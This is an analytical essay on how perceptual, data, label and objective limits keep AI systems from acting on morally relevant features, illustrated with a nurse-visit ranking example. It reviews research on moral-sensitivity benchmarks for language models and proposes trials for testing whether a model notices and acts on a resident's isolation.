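# Perceptual Limits and the Values an AI System Can Act On

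## How a feature of the world reaches a decision, or fails to

An AI system's perceptual limits are the limits that its inputs, its training data and the categories used in that data place on what it can take into account. They matter ethically because they exclude some morally relevant features, which are facts that bear on what someone ought to do, such as a person's pain or a promise made last week. A system detects a feature when it registers the feature from its inputs, whether or not the feature then affects what it does. Moral sensitivity is the broader ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as a basis for action. A system can lack this sensitivity to a feature even if nobody decided that the feature should not count.

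The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Information and invariance in normative choice* (1986) that any principle of choice uses some types of information and ignores others, usually implicitly. In an AI system, a form or a budget may exclude information, possibly with no principle behind the exclusion. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, points out that a system has to work out which aspects of a situation are relevant before it can apply any norm, and that current approaches offer no general method for doing so.

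### Six places to lose a feature

Suppose a town offers home visits to older residents. It has too few nurses to visit everyone, so it uses a model to rank people, with the stated aim of sending nurses where a visit will do the most good. The programme records illness in some detail but not isolation. Joan and Peter have identical records. Both are 81, with heart failure, the same prescriptions and one hospital stay last winter. The records don't show that Peter's daughter lives next door and eats with him most evenings, or that Joan last had a conversation nine days ago, with a delivery driver.

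Joan's isolation goes unrecorded because the intake form has no box for it. The nurse who filled in the form may well have noticed it, but that observation never reached the system. In other systems, the equivalent of the form is a sensor, such as a camera that records no sound.

Suppose the town adds a box for "lives alone". Joan ticks yes, but so does Peter, and a man whose son shares the house and never speaks to him ticks no. Now the loss happens at the category. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the same thing happening to a number. One of them spent six months as a data scientist inside a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan and had poor credit. Outside suppliers gave CarCorp credit scores as ranges, such as 476 to 525, while the team needed to know whether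 a score was above 500. For applicants in that range the team's models did slightly better than a coin flip at best. (Many systems inherit their categories from shared codes and standards, so one bad box can travel a long way.)

The next step is the training signal, which is the set of labels, ratings or scores from which a system learns what to predict or prefer. If the town trains its model on past hospital admissions, isolation will count only to the extent that it puts people in hospital. The town could instead ask nurses which of two visits did more good and fit a value model to their answers. A value model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers by how good they are, such as the reward model developers use to train a chatbot. But if the nurses judge from the paper file, their answers will contain no information about isolation, even if the model has access to it.

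A feature can get through all of this and still end up with a learned weight near zero, because training rewards accuracy overall and a rare case adds little to it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. One of them had built an essay scorer with a six-point scale and adopted the field's usual accuracy measure. The more accurate model gave out twos, threes, fours and fives and never a six, and some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get one. The scale had a top mark, and the fitted model had no use for it. (When a feature is missing from the inputs altogether, the weights of the features that remain can absorb part of its effect, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.)

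The objective is the quantity a system is built or trained to increase. It is usually a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the everyday examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Neth mostly studies proxies that depend on only *k* of the *n* features that determine a state's true value, with *k* smaller than *n*. This report calls them subset proxies. One proxy can also replace another. At CarCorp, a "good" applicant came to mean one whom a dealer could finance, then one whom a dealer had approved, then one with a score above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, and each link can leave out something about the applicant.

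A system can detect a feature perfectly well and still not act on it, because its objective leaves the feature out. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulated a small world where people get thirsty and ask for water, and a learner can either serve them or do its own task for a reward. In one version, the learner's input included each person's thirst, but nothing in its objective depended on it. Balogh proved that such a learner trains in exactly the same way no matter what counts as harm to the other person, and checked this by inverting every harm label. The learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions, came out bit-for-bit identical. In a later test, a learner of this kind let requests lapse at a rate of 0.354 per time step, and a better sensor would not have changed that. The theorem covers only a learner whose whole objective is its own reward. Balogh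 does not extend it to richer training or to what a large language model may know about care.

The last step is action. The town might detect isolation, weigh it properly and still have nothing to offer Joan except a nurse who changes dressings. Cut-offs matter at this step too. An early version of the CarCorp project would have sent each applicant to the dealer most likely to lend to them. In the later version, the company would have recommended only people above 500, whatever dealers had done for people below that line. Balogh reports a subtler failure, in which behaviour from training can persist after someone has corrected the learner's measure of harm. The construction therefore includes a veto that blocks harmful actions at execution.

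Fixing an early stage doesn't help if a later stage still discards the feature. Once a stage has dropped the feature, later stages can only guess at it from whatever other information was recorded.

### Same observation, same treatment

That last point can be stated formally. In a situation *s*, the system receives an observation *O(s)*, which is everything about the situation that reaches it. A policy π turns observations into actions, so the action in *s* is π(*O(s)*). If two situations *s* and *s′* produce the same observation, then π(*O(s)*) = π(*O(s′)*), however intelligent the system is. If the policy chooses at random, each action has the same probability in both situations, so Joan and Peter get the same odds.

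What is the best policy under this constraint? For each observation, it picks the action with the highest average value over all the situations that could have produced that observation, each weighted by its probability. Some numbers show how this works. Among people with Joan's record, suppose that those who are isolated gain 10 from a visit, and that the rest lose 4, because a stranger disrupts their day and they had company already. Not visiting is worth 0. If a fraction *p* of the group is isolated, the average value of a visit is

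10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4.

At even odds this comes to +3, so the best policy is to visit everyone. It falls to −1.2 if one in five is isolated, and the best policy is then to visit no one. The best policy changes at *p* = 2/7, about 29%. Visiting a random half of the group halves the average, so a lottery never beats the better of visiting everyone and visiting no one.

So whether Joan gets a visit depends on how many of the people who share her record also share her situation. If she moved to a town where fewer of them do, she would lose her visit, though nothing about her had changed. Both towns treat isolation as important, since both included the gain of 10 in the sum. But Peter gets an unwelcome visit in the town that visits everyone, and Joan gets no visit in the other. Each town's estimate, +3 or −1.2, is correct for the group, so an audit that checks only whether predictions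 are right on average will find nothing wrong.

Hospital data suggest that this does come up in practice, even though real records are long and few people share one exactly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score with nine inputs. Grouping patients whose nine inputs were identical gave 669 groups, and any formula that uses only those inputs must give everyone in a group the same answer. Physicians could also examine the patients, and their decisions to admit or discharge still carried some information about which patients in a group would come to harm. Alur and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because most of the groups held just a handful of people. When they grouped patients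 by the score itself, which gives much larger groups, the physicians' decisions remained informative at most score levels.

CarCorp's business analyst faced the same problem. Two applicants could match on age, income and housing payment but have "wildly different credit scores", so a dealer could lend to one and not the other. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its applicants, and the analyst told the researchers that for the rest, "we have no way of knowing".

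Inputs like X-rays hardly ever match exactly, so the idea needs loosening. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) defines a set of cases as indistinguishable, relative to a chosen class of models, if no model's predictions covary with the outcome within the set by more than a small tolerance α (|Cov(*f(X)*, *Y*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in the class, where *X* is the input and *Y* the outcome). A physician who can still sort the cases in such a set by outcome is contributing something that the models lack. In diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, physicians' judgement could improve on the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians did no better than the algorithms on average.

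This is an ambiguous test for missing inputs, because the physician may know something that isn't in the X-ray or may be reading the X-ray in a way that no model in the class can copy. A new sensor would help only in the first case. Exact matches, where available, don't have this ambiguity.

The human who supplies the training signal can also have a limited view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outcomes and the system infers from their choices how good each outcome is. In the standard model, a person prefers *s* to *s′* with probability σ(β(*G(s)* − *G(s′)*)), where *G* is the true value of an outcome, β measures how reliably the person picks the better one, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. Lang and colleagues then consider a system that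 observes everything and raters who observe only part. If comparisons are unlimited and the same outcome always produces the same observation, the system infers, up to a constant, the average of *G* over the situations that the rater believes could lie behind the observation, rather than *G(s)* itself.

In the town example, suppose the model gets a recording of a phone call that makes Joan's isolation obvious, but the raters see only her file. If the raters think half of the people with such files are isolated, the value model learns +3 for a visit to either Joan or Peter, with or without the recording. The number depends on the raters' belief, so if they wrongly think one in five is isolated, the value model learns −1.2, even though the true average in the town is +3.

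In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an AI that shows a person pictures from two possible worlds, one of which has a genocide under way somewhere obscure. The pictures look alike, so the person rates the worlds about equally, despite caring a great deal about the difference. In Wentworth's account, people's values depend on what is going on inside things, even when those things look the same from outside.

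### Did detection settle it, or did a choice?

Someone who finds that isolation has no effect on the town's rankings will want to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The programme needs data if it couldn't detect isolation. But if it decided not to count isolation, the data will go unused, and the remedy is to argue with the people who run the programme.

Two experiments can separate the two explanations. The first keeps the stated aims fixed and changes what the programme can detect. Nurses might telephone a few hundred residents to find out who is isolated and add the answers to the file, after which the team rebuilds the ranking. The second experiment rewrites the aims to name isolation, and the team rebuilds the ranking from the original data.

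| Does better detection alone change who gets a visit? | Do new aims alone change it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Detection settled it. The aims already covered isolation. |
| No | Yes | Choice settled it. The information was there and the aims passed over it. |
| No | No | Both stand in the way, or no available action responds to isolation. Change both together. |
| Yes | Yes | Part of the feature was getting through, perhaps by way of missed appointments. |

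The first experiment has to carry the new information into the labels and the objective as well as the inputs. If we only add a column to the inputs and rerun the old model, the old objective may have no place for that column, as with Balogh's thirsty people. We might then conclude that the town doesn't care about isolation, when the objective may leave isolation out because nobody could measure it. Neth gives difficulty of measurement as the motive for subset proxies. A feature can therefore drop out several stages away from the cause.

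The experiments are also less reliable when the stated aim is vague. "The most good" covers isolation on almost any reading. But if the aim is "clinical need", which may or may not cover it, two honest people can rebuild the ranking differently and reach opposite verdicts. I would take that as a sign that the aim is unclear, and have the town settle what it means before anyone blames the data.

Meeting minutes that show the town discussed isolation and turned it down are good evidence of a choice. European law will make such records more common. Under the part of the EU's AI Act reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, a system's technical documentation must include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, what the system "is designed to optimise for", and decisions about trade-offs. However, the rules for the high-risk systems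 listed in the Act's Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

It is much harder to interpret documents that don't mention isolation. Nobody may have thought of it, or the town may have excluded it on principle without saying so. Suppose the town's policy is that equally ill people get equal priority. Some people would defend this as a moral position, and it rules out isolation by treating equally ill people as alike, however isolated they are. Sen notes that constraints of this sort usually follow from a principle without appearing in its wording. A record of rejection therefore supports the verdict of choice, but a missing record doesn't strongly support either verdict, so the conclusion has to rest mostly on the two experiments.

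### The objection that data are chosen too

A critic will reply that talking about "detection" excuses the people responsible. People designed the form and decided which data to buy, so if isolation is missing, it is missing because of their choices.

The premise is true, and the CarCorp project shows how many such choices there can be. The team wanted to predict which dealer would lend to which applicant, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team changed the target to credit scores. American credit-reporting law barred the company from fetching exact scores without the applicant's consent. The team tried free data first, but none of it helped. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but couldn't tell beforehand whether the data would be useful, and didn't buy them. Two months later the company halted the project. Each of these steps affected which applicants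 might get a loan. Passi and Barocas found that the people involved never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that cost and the availability of data shaped it far more than anyone's moral commitments did.

The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest the same thing. The data scientists they interviewed built prediction targets out of whatever data they had. They would give up some validity, meaning how well the target captured what they meant to measure, for a simpler or cheaper model. Several were strict about predictive accuracy, and one would not go ahead with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule like that excludes a target that captures the right thing but is hard to predict, and lets through one that is easy to predict but captures slightly the wrong thing. A value can therefore be lost without anyone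 having a view about it.

Every stage therefore involves a choice, but the choices are about different things. A town that leaves isolation off the form because the survey costs too much has made a choice about money, while one that leaves it off because it reserves visits for the sick has made a choice about isolation. If accurate information about isolation arrived for free, the first town would use it and the second would not. Both are answerable for what happens to Joan, but this difference predicts what will change their behaviour.

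Sometimes information is missing because of both a practical limit and a choice about values. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed, the developer of a maths tutoring platform, made do with limited test scores. Further testing was expensive and hard to arrange, but the developer would have opposed it anyway because it takes time out of a crowded school calendar. The developer valued the students' time, which doesn't mean they considered accurate measurement of learning worthless.

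Cost can also be an excuse. If a town says it can't afford a short telephone survey just after paying for an expensive upgrade that makes its illness scores slightly more accurate, it has revealed something about how much isolation matters to it. Its claim should be judged against what the same people spent on features they did want. The explanation can also change over time. Once someone has shown the town that a single question on the phone would identify Joan, and the town leaves the form unchanged, it can no longer explain missing her by saying it couldn't tell.

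## Testing whether a system notices what is morally relevant

Suppose the town replaces its intake form with a language model that reads the nurses' full visit notes. Joan's nurse wrote down the remark about the delivery driver, so the input now contains it, along with three pages about dressings, tablets and parking. The model may still overlook the remark. The town can test for this, but the test needs some care, because a model can register a fact and leave it out of its answer, and even when it mentions the fact, it may not act on it.

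### Noticing before judging

Several philosophers hold that acting well depends largely on how a person sees the situation before starting to weigh reasons. In her Yale Review essay *The Idea of Perfection*, Iris Murdoch describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile, though she behaves perfectly towards her throughout. Then M begins to suspect herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and in time comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that the whole change takes place in M's mind.

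Murdoch thought that M had been morally active all along, even though her conduct never changed. The philosophers she was arguing against located morality in choice and outward action, so on their view M had done nothing of moral interest. For Murdoch, freedom consists largely in trying to see a particular person or thing clearly. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes her line that by the time a choice arrives, "most of the business of choosing is already over". She also admitted that some people would say M was deluding herself; a new description of someone isn't always more accurate than the old one.

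John McDowell described virtue as a sort of perceptual capacity, the ability to recognise what a situation requires. He didn't think a code of rules could replace it, because however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases (Graff, 2024, *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*).

Kant asks people to test a maxim, the principle they are acting on, by considering whether everyone could act on it. But a maxim mentions only some features of a situation, and the test doesn't determine which. Barbara Herman, who works in the Kantian tradition, argues that people see situations through "rules of moral salience", which pick out such things as lying, stealing and helping as morally important. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that a person can hold only finitely many rules, while almost anything can matter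 in the right context. Yellow shoelaces, for example, matter if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. Herman could say that the rule about promises already covers the shoelaces, but Tsu replies that someone sincerely committed to that rule could still fail to notice, after a long day, that the laces matter.

Designers of AI systems can easily end up in the same position. If the town tells its model to take loneliness into account, the model still has to recognise that a nine-day-old chat with a delivery driver falls under that rule. Herman would probably agree that the rule alone isn't enough. In her lectures *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares moral competence to reading, as a learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgement and action. Someone who can date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi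 is not musically literate.

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, connect these ideas with the psychology of attention. They discuss Laurence Blum's example of two seated subway passengers who both see a woman standing with two full shopping bags, though only one is aware that she is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner propose that attention tends to go to "moral difference-makers", the features of a situation that matter morally, and that changing what people attend to can change what they decide. Most of these features are ordinary facts, such as someone wincing, so the theory doesn't require anyone to perceive wrongness itself.

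Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, objects that the evidence for this theory mostly concerns thinking rather than perceiving, and that the theory also has to explain what directs attention. Toribio Mateas looks for the answer in how accessible different perceptions and thoughts are to a person. The border between perceiving and thinking may not matter much for a language model, because it receives the nurse's notes as text. What directs the model's attention does matter, and that direction has to come from its training and instructions.

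### Would a useful system learn to notice anyway?

Useful systems may learn to notice what is morally relevant without special effort. A system that predicts what people will do, buy or write will predict better if it keeps track of what they care about. Grief can explain why a customer has stopped answering letters, and a broken promise can explain the tone of the next email. An assistant that books a steakhouse for a vegetarian's birthday will get a poor rating. Because values affect so much of human behaviour, training a system to be accurate or to please its users should lead it to represent them, much as training a vision system leads it to represent edges. If so, more capable systems should miss less. The argument is stronger because most morally relevant facts are ordinary ones, and a system can learn to recognise a wince without any theory of ethics.

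I find this persuasive for a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of writing about what matters to people, but much less so for the town's original ranking model. The argument covers only features that show up in what the system learns to predict, and loneliness barely shows up in a table of hospital admissions. Learning from ratings is also likely to favour people who complain over people who suffer quietly, because ratings reflect complaints.

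Another weakness of the argument is that it gives a system a reason to represent values but not to act on them. Balogh's simulated learner showed that these are different. Similarly, a con artist needs to understand a victim's fears in order to exploit them.

Graff also questions whether learning from examples can produce moral sensitivity at all. People can learn from a handful of examples how to treat a new case because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, a background of common practices and reactions. A machine without that background may extend the same examples in ways that no person would. Rules don't solve the problem either. For example, whether a care robot should alert a patient's family depends on the patient's ability to decide for himself and on how overbearing the family is, which can show in a tone of voice or in how often they visit. Graff concludes that AI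 systems are unlikely to have full moral competence, but may be workable in limited areas of public morality where such sensitivity matters less.

This general argument about kinds of design doesn't establish how often any particular system will go wrong. A language model has at least been trained on a great deal of text about overbearing families, but we need to measure how much that helps it in a new case.

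### Detecting, reporting and acting

A test can show that a system detects a feature, that it reports the feature when asked, or that the feature changes what it does. Any one or two of these can be true without the rest.

Detection is the hardest to observe directly. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a small classifier on them to identify whether a case involves an isolated person. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Without that access, researchers have to infer detection from differences in the model's output.

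It is much easier to give the model a case and ask it to list what matters morally. But the request is itself a hint that there is something to find, and people usually don't get that hint in real situations. Someone asked to look for discomfort on a subway train will probably notice a woman struggling with her bags, even if they might have missed her otherwise.

To test action, the tester gives the system an ordinary job and checks whether the outcome differs when the feature is present. Murdoch's example of M shows why this can't be the only measurement. M's view of her daughter-in-law changed completely but her behaviour didn't change at all, so a test of behaviour would give her the same score before and after. The opposite can happen too. The town's model might move Joan up the list because she keeps missing appointments, without its output ever mentioning that she is alone.

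Many published tests fall between asking a model to report what is morally relevant and observing how it acts. They describe a situation, ask the model which of two things it would do, and record the letter it picks. Making a choice is closer to acting than listing considerations is, but the choice has no consequences, and the options already reveal what is at stake.

### Finding the feature in a cluttered case

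Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, set out to test reporting under more realistic conditions. They argue that the short stories in most ethics benchmarks already pick out much of what the model should have to find for itself. The writer keeps only the details that plainly matter and leaves out the weather and the furniture. Verbs such as "steal" or "lie" mark what is wrong, and the story usually ends in an explicit dilemma. Even a reader who missed these cues could assume that every detail was included for a reason. They call features presented in this way pre-highlighted.

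Their first experiment used twelve stories of this kind from four published collections. Six language models and a group of lay people answered the same five questions about each story: which features are morally relevant, how much each one matters, why it matters, what the overall verdict should be, and what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without a marking scheme, and picked the better one on each of the five points.

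To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength β*ᵢ* such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)).

On a scale that sets lay people's answers at zero, GPT-4o scored +0.33 for picking out the morally important features, OpenAI's o1 +0.24, DeepSeek's V3 +0.17 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not differ significantly from lay people, and none of the six models did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five questions.

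The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection of 351 true-to-life narratives, so they could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the morally loaded language, and the relevant facts were now mixed with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out the important features fell to −0.35, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek −0.14, all significantly below the lay people. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from the lay people. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the weakness was concentrated at the start of the process, as the philosophers would have expected.

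By the formula above, a strength of +0.14 means that Claude's answer beat the lay answer about 53% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%, so the reversal is real but fairly modest. The lay answers were also a demanding standard, because the researchers collected several for each story and kept only the best, but used each model's first answer.

This selection happened in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. But each experiment used a different set of lay answers as its zero point, and the judges changed from mostly North American to mostly British. If the second group of lay writers happened to do better, every model's score would fall. The new cases were also unfamiliar as well as cluttered, unlike the old ones. A cleaner experiment would use one set of cases and vary only the clutter.

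These results also depend on what the judges were able to see. In the second experiment, the judges rated answers from professional moral philosophers no higher than those of lay people. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the judges may have been unable to tell that they were. On average, 73% of the judges in a comparison chose the more popular answer. If around ten judges had chosen at random, the figure would still be a little over 60%. Kilov and colleagues found that the agreement was well beyond chance, but individual taste could still have influenced the ratings a lot. They acknowledge that differences in style between people and models may also have affected the ratings.

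### Ignoring what doesn't matter

A system that notices morally relevant features should also ignore irrelevant ones. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their idea from experiments on people. In one study, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls, and in another they were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The researchers assembled sixty distractors (thirty short stories and thirty images), divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant story describes a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk, foul-smelling stranger grabbing your sleeve outside a train station. They left out events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their ordinary duties.

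They then took cases from existing benchmarks, put a story before each one, joined by the word "Later", and measured how much the probability of each answer shifted. In some cases the model had to choose an action, either where one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, or in a dilemma. In others it had to judge what someone else had done. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three much smaller ones, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which have three or four billion parameters each. The table gives the average size of the shift after an unpleasant story, in percentage points.

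| Task | GPT-4.1 | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action when one is clearly right | 1.4 | 3.3 to 30.7 |
| Choosing an action in a dilemma | 11.4 | 16.3 to 20.4 |
| Judging someone else's conduct to be wrong | 35.4 | 27.5 to 48.5 |

Only Llama showed the headline result, a shift of thirty points in clear cases. Its probability of choosing the right action fell from 96% to 66% after an unpleasant story. But it fell to 75% after a neutral one, so most of the drop came from including any story at all. GPT-4.1 hardly changed in these cases, but this alone doesn't show that larger models have solved the problem.

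The last row of the table suggests otherwise. When GPT-4.1 judged other people's conduct, its average probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 55% with no story to 61% after a neutral one and 87% after an unpleasant one. Its answers changed more than those of two of the three small models. This task placed the story in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, which may have given the story more influence. Many of the situations were probably also less clear-cut than a hit-and-run. Still, someone who had tested GPT-4.1 only on clear choices of action would have missed this effect.

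When Shaw and colleagues used the prompt to tell the models to ignore morally irrelevant context, the effect did not consistently shrink, and for Gemma and Llama it grew. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case it reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and it predicted the user's behaviour from that, which is a reasonable way to predict what a person would do but a poor way to decide what to do.

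Distractors test whether a model responds to things it should ignore. A model can pass such a test and still overlook something important, which is the fault that affects Joan. The town would want to test for both faults.

### A larger test with a better result

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, combined the two kinds of test and reached a more favourable conclusion than either of the earlier papers. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases across four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders, and fifty combinations of moral themes. The themes come from a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five types, so a concern outside those types may go untested. To add clutter, they began some prompts with one of the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used, added irrelevant details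 to some cases, and placed others after an unrelated chat.

Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the clutter. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all considerably newer than the models in the 2025 experiments. A separate program measured how closely the two lists matched, but no person or model judged their quality. The program converted each feature into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. For every feature in one list, it found the closest vector in the other and averaged the scores for these matches. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

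Two lists about moral matters will look somewhat alike even when the cases have nothing in common. To allow for this, Kilov and colleagues compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which gave floors between 0.57 and 0.69. The scores for clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model scored well above its own floor. The lists often changed in length, but their content seemed to stay much the same. To check that the measure could detect failure, they also tested a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and several of its scores were at or below the floor.

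This result is much better than the one from 2025, possibly because newer models are more capable, as we would expect from the argument from usefulness. But the two studies also measured different things. The 2025 study tested whether a model could produce a better list than a good human answer, while MORPH-1K tests whether it produces a similar list twice.

The cases also differ in a way that probably makes MORPH-1K easier. GPT-5.4 wrote the MORPH-1K cases, and an automatic filter kept those with a high proportion of morally charged words, preferring the clearest examples of each theme. Such words were deliberately removed from the cases in the 2025 experiment. Adding irrelevant details to a MORPH-1K case lowers the proportion of morally charged words, but a reader can still use those words as a guide. We can't tell from either study how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would do on the plainly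 worded cases that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

Averaging can also hide a missing feature. Suppose a model lists eight features in the clean case. In the cluttered version, seven reappear with match scores of 0.86, but the eighth is missing and its closest match scores only 0.60. The average is then (7 × 0.86 + 0.60) / 8, or about 0.83, well within the range that the eight models achieved. If the missing feature is the victim's age, or the fact that Joan is alone, it may be the one that should have settled the case. The comparison also pooled three answers from each model for each version, so a feature counted as present if it appeared in any of them, whereas a deployed system often gets only one try.

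As the paper acknowledges, a model could get a perfect score for stability without noticing what is morally relevant. It could answer every case with "harm, fairness, honesty and respect", or overlook isolation in both the clean and cluttered versions of a case. MORPH-1K assumes, based on earlier comparisons with people, that the models do well on clean cases, and tests only whether clutter makes them worse.

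Let *F(x)* be the features a system reports for case *x*. A stability test checks that *F(x + noise)* is close to *F(x)*. Sensitivity to a feature *m* also requires *F(x without m)* to differ from *F(x)* by the loss of *m* and anything that depended on it. Testing this requires a version of the case with *m* removed.

Even if a model lists the same features each time, its verdicts may vary. In another part of their study, Shaw and colleagues gave models 250 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Distractors moved the probabilities of some verdicts by as much as 28 points on average, yet the moral values the models cited in their explanations didn't vary significantly. So a distractor can apparently change how a model uses a consideration without changing whether the model mentions it. A model affected in this way would still pass an evaluation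 that collects only lists of features.

### A test with a camera

In text, it is hard to separate seeing a feature from recognising that it matters. Separating them is easier with a car's pedestrian detector, since nobody doubts that a child in the road matters, and the designers built the detector to find people. The remaining test is whether the detector finds everyone equally well.

To check whether a detector notices children as reliably as adults, testers label each pedestrian in a large set of street images as a child or an adult, run the detector, and compute each group's miss rate, the share of labelled people the detector failed to mark. Suppose it misses 300 of 1,000 children and 200 of 1,000 adults. The miss rates are 30% and 20%, so the detector is more likely to miss a child than an adult.

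If a detector misses 30% of children and 20% of adults, the remedy depends on what causes the difference. Children are shorter, so at the same distance they take up fewer pixels. Suppose the detector misses 40% of people who appear small in the image and 10% of those who appear large, whatever their age. Then two thirds of the children and one third of the adults must have appeared small, and size accounts for the whole difference. A sharper camera should help, while adding more photographs of nearby children to the training set probably wouldn't. If the detector still missed children more often than adults of the same apparent size, the training data or the fitted model would be the more likely cause. In either case, the 30% miss rate is the figure that matters to a parent, and a tester who reported only the size-adjusted comparison would be hiding it.

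Miss rates measure detection rather than action. A detector may miss a child in one frame but find her in the next, in time for the car to brake. Or it may find her in every frame while the planning software brakes too late. A full test would therefore also record where the car stops, and would repeat the run on the same street without the child, since a car that brakes either way hasn't shown that it detected her.

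### Running the test

The town can apply this to its model with four kinds of trial. It should begin with two people whose medical records match, like Joan and Peter, so that the only difference that ought to matter is how isolated each one is.

For the clean case, the tester writes a short note stating plainly that Joan lives alone, has no regular visitors and last spoke to anyone nine days ago. The model then lists what matters in deciding whom to visit. If it leaves out isolation even here, clutter isn't what causes it to miss the feature.

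The noisy case buries the same facts in realistic notes, which should not contain the word "isolated". Between a change of tablets and a complaint about the parking, the nurse might record that Joan asked the delivery driver in for tea and he couldn't stay. It helps to use several kinds of noise, including neutral text, because Llama's answers changed so much when a neutral story came first.

In the third version, the tester keeps the noise but removes the feature by replacing the remark about the driver with something of similar length, such as a supper with her daughter next door. Deleting the line would shorten the notes, and the model might respond to that. The tester also has to check for other clues, such as an unopened birthday card, that would leave the feature in the notes.

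The tester should run the action task first, or in a separate session, although it is described last here, because asking a model to list moral considerations reveals what the test is about. The tester asks for next week's visiting schedule without mentioning loneliness or ethics, then compares the schedules the model produces from the noisy notes with those it produces when the feature is absent. The tester also swaps the names, so that a preference for whoever comes first isn't mistaken for concern for Joan. The available actions should include one that would help, perhaps a weekly phone call.

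A harder version of the test gives the model a task that would cause harm if carried out as given. The model might be asked to cut the nurses' driving time by a fifth, when the obvious way is to drop the one visit Joan gets each week. Researchers then check whether it keeps the visit, raises the problem with a person, or drops the visit without comment. Matching trials, in which the patient who would lose the visit has plenty of company, will show whether the model raises the same concern about every patient.

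| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't list isolation even in the clean case | It doesn't treat isolation as relevant to this decision. |
| It lists isolation in the clean case but not in the noisy one | It fails to pick the feature out of the clutter. |
| It lists isolation even after the tester has removed it | It is giving a stock answer, or some other clue remains. |
| It lists isolation only when present, but the schedule never changes | It reports the feature and doesn't use it. The instructions or the objective may be the cause. |
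| It doesn't list isolation, but the schedule changes | It is responding to the feature, or to something that goes with it, without reporting it. |

One pair of patients is weak evidence, so the town needs many cases, with different people and different signs of isolation. If the feature raises Joan's chance of a visit from 50% to 70%, the town needs about 90 trials with the feature and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the cases should come from people who had no part in building the system, such as home carers or the residents themselves. The team that drew up the original form didn't think to ask about isolation, and may overlook other things when designing the test.

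## Checking what the training signal records

Suppose the new model passes these trials, picking the delivery driver out of the nurse's notes and recognizing that Joan is alone. The town now trains it to rank residents, and the only outcome the town has on file for everyone is past hospital admissions. Those admissions become the label, the recorded answer the model is trained to predict for each case. If isolated people reach hospital less often than their health would suggest, the model will learn to rank Joan lower because she is alone, and the extra information will have made its ranking worse.

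### How an easy label takes over

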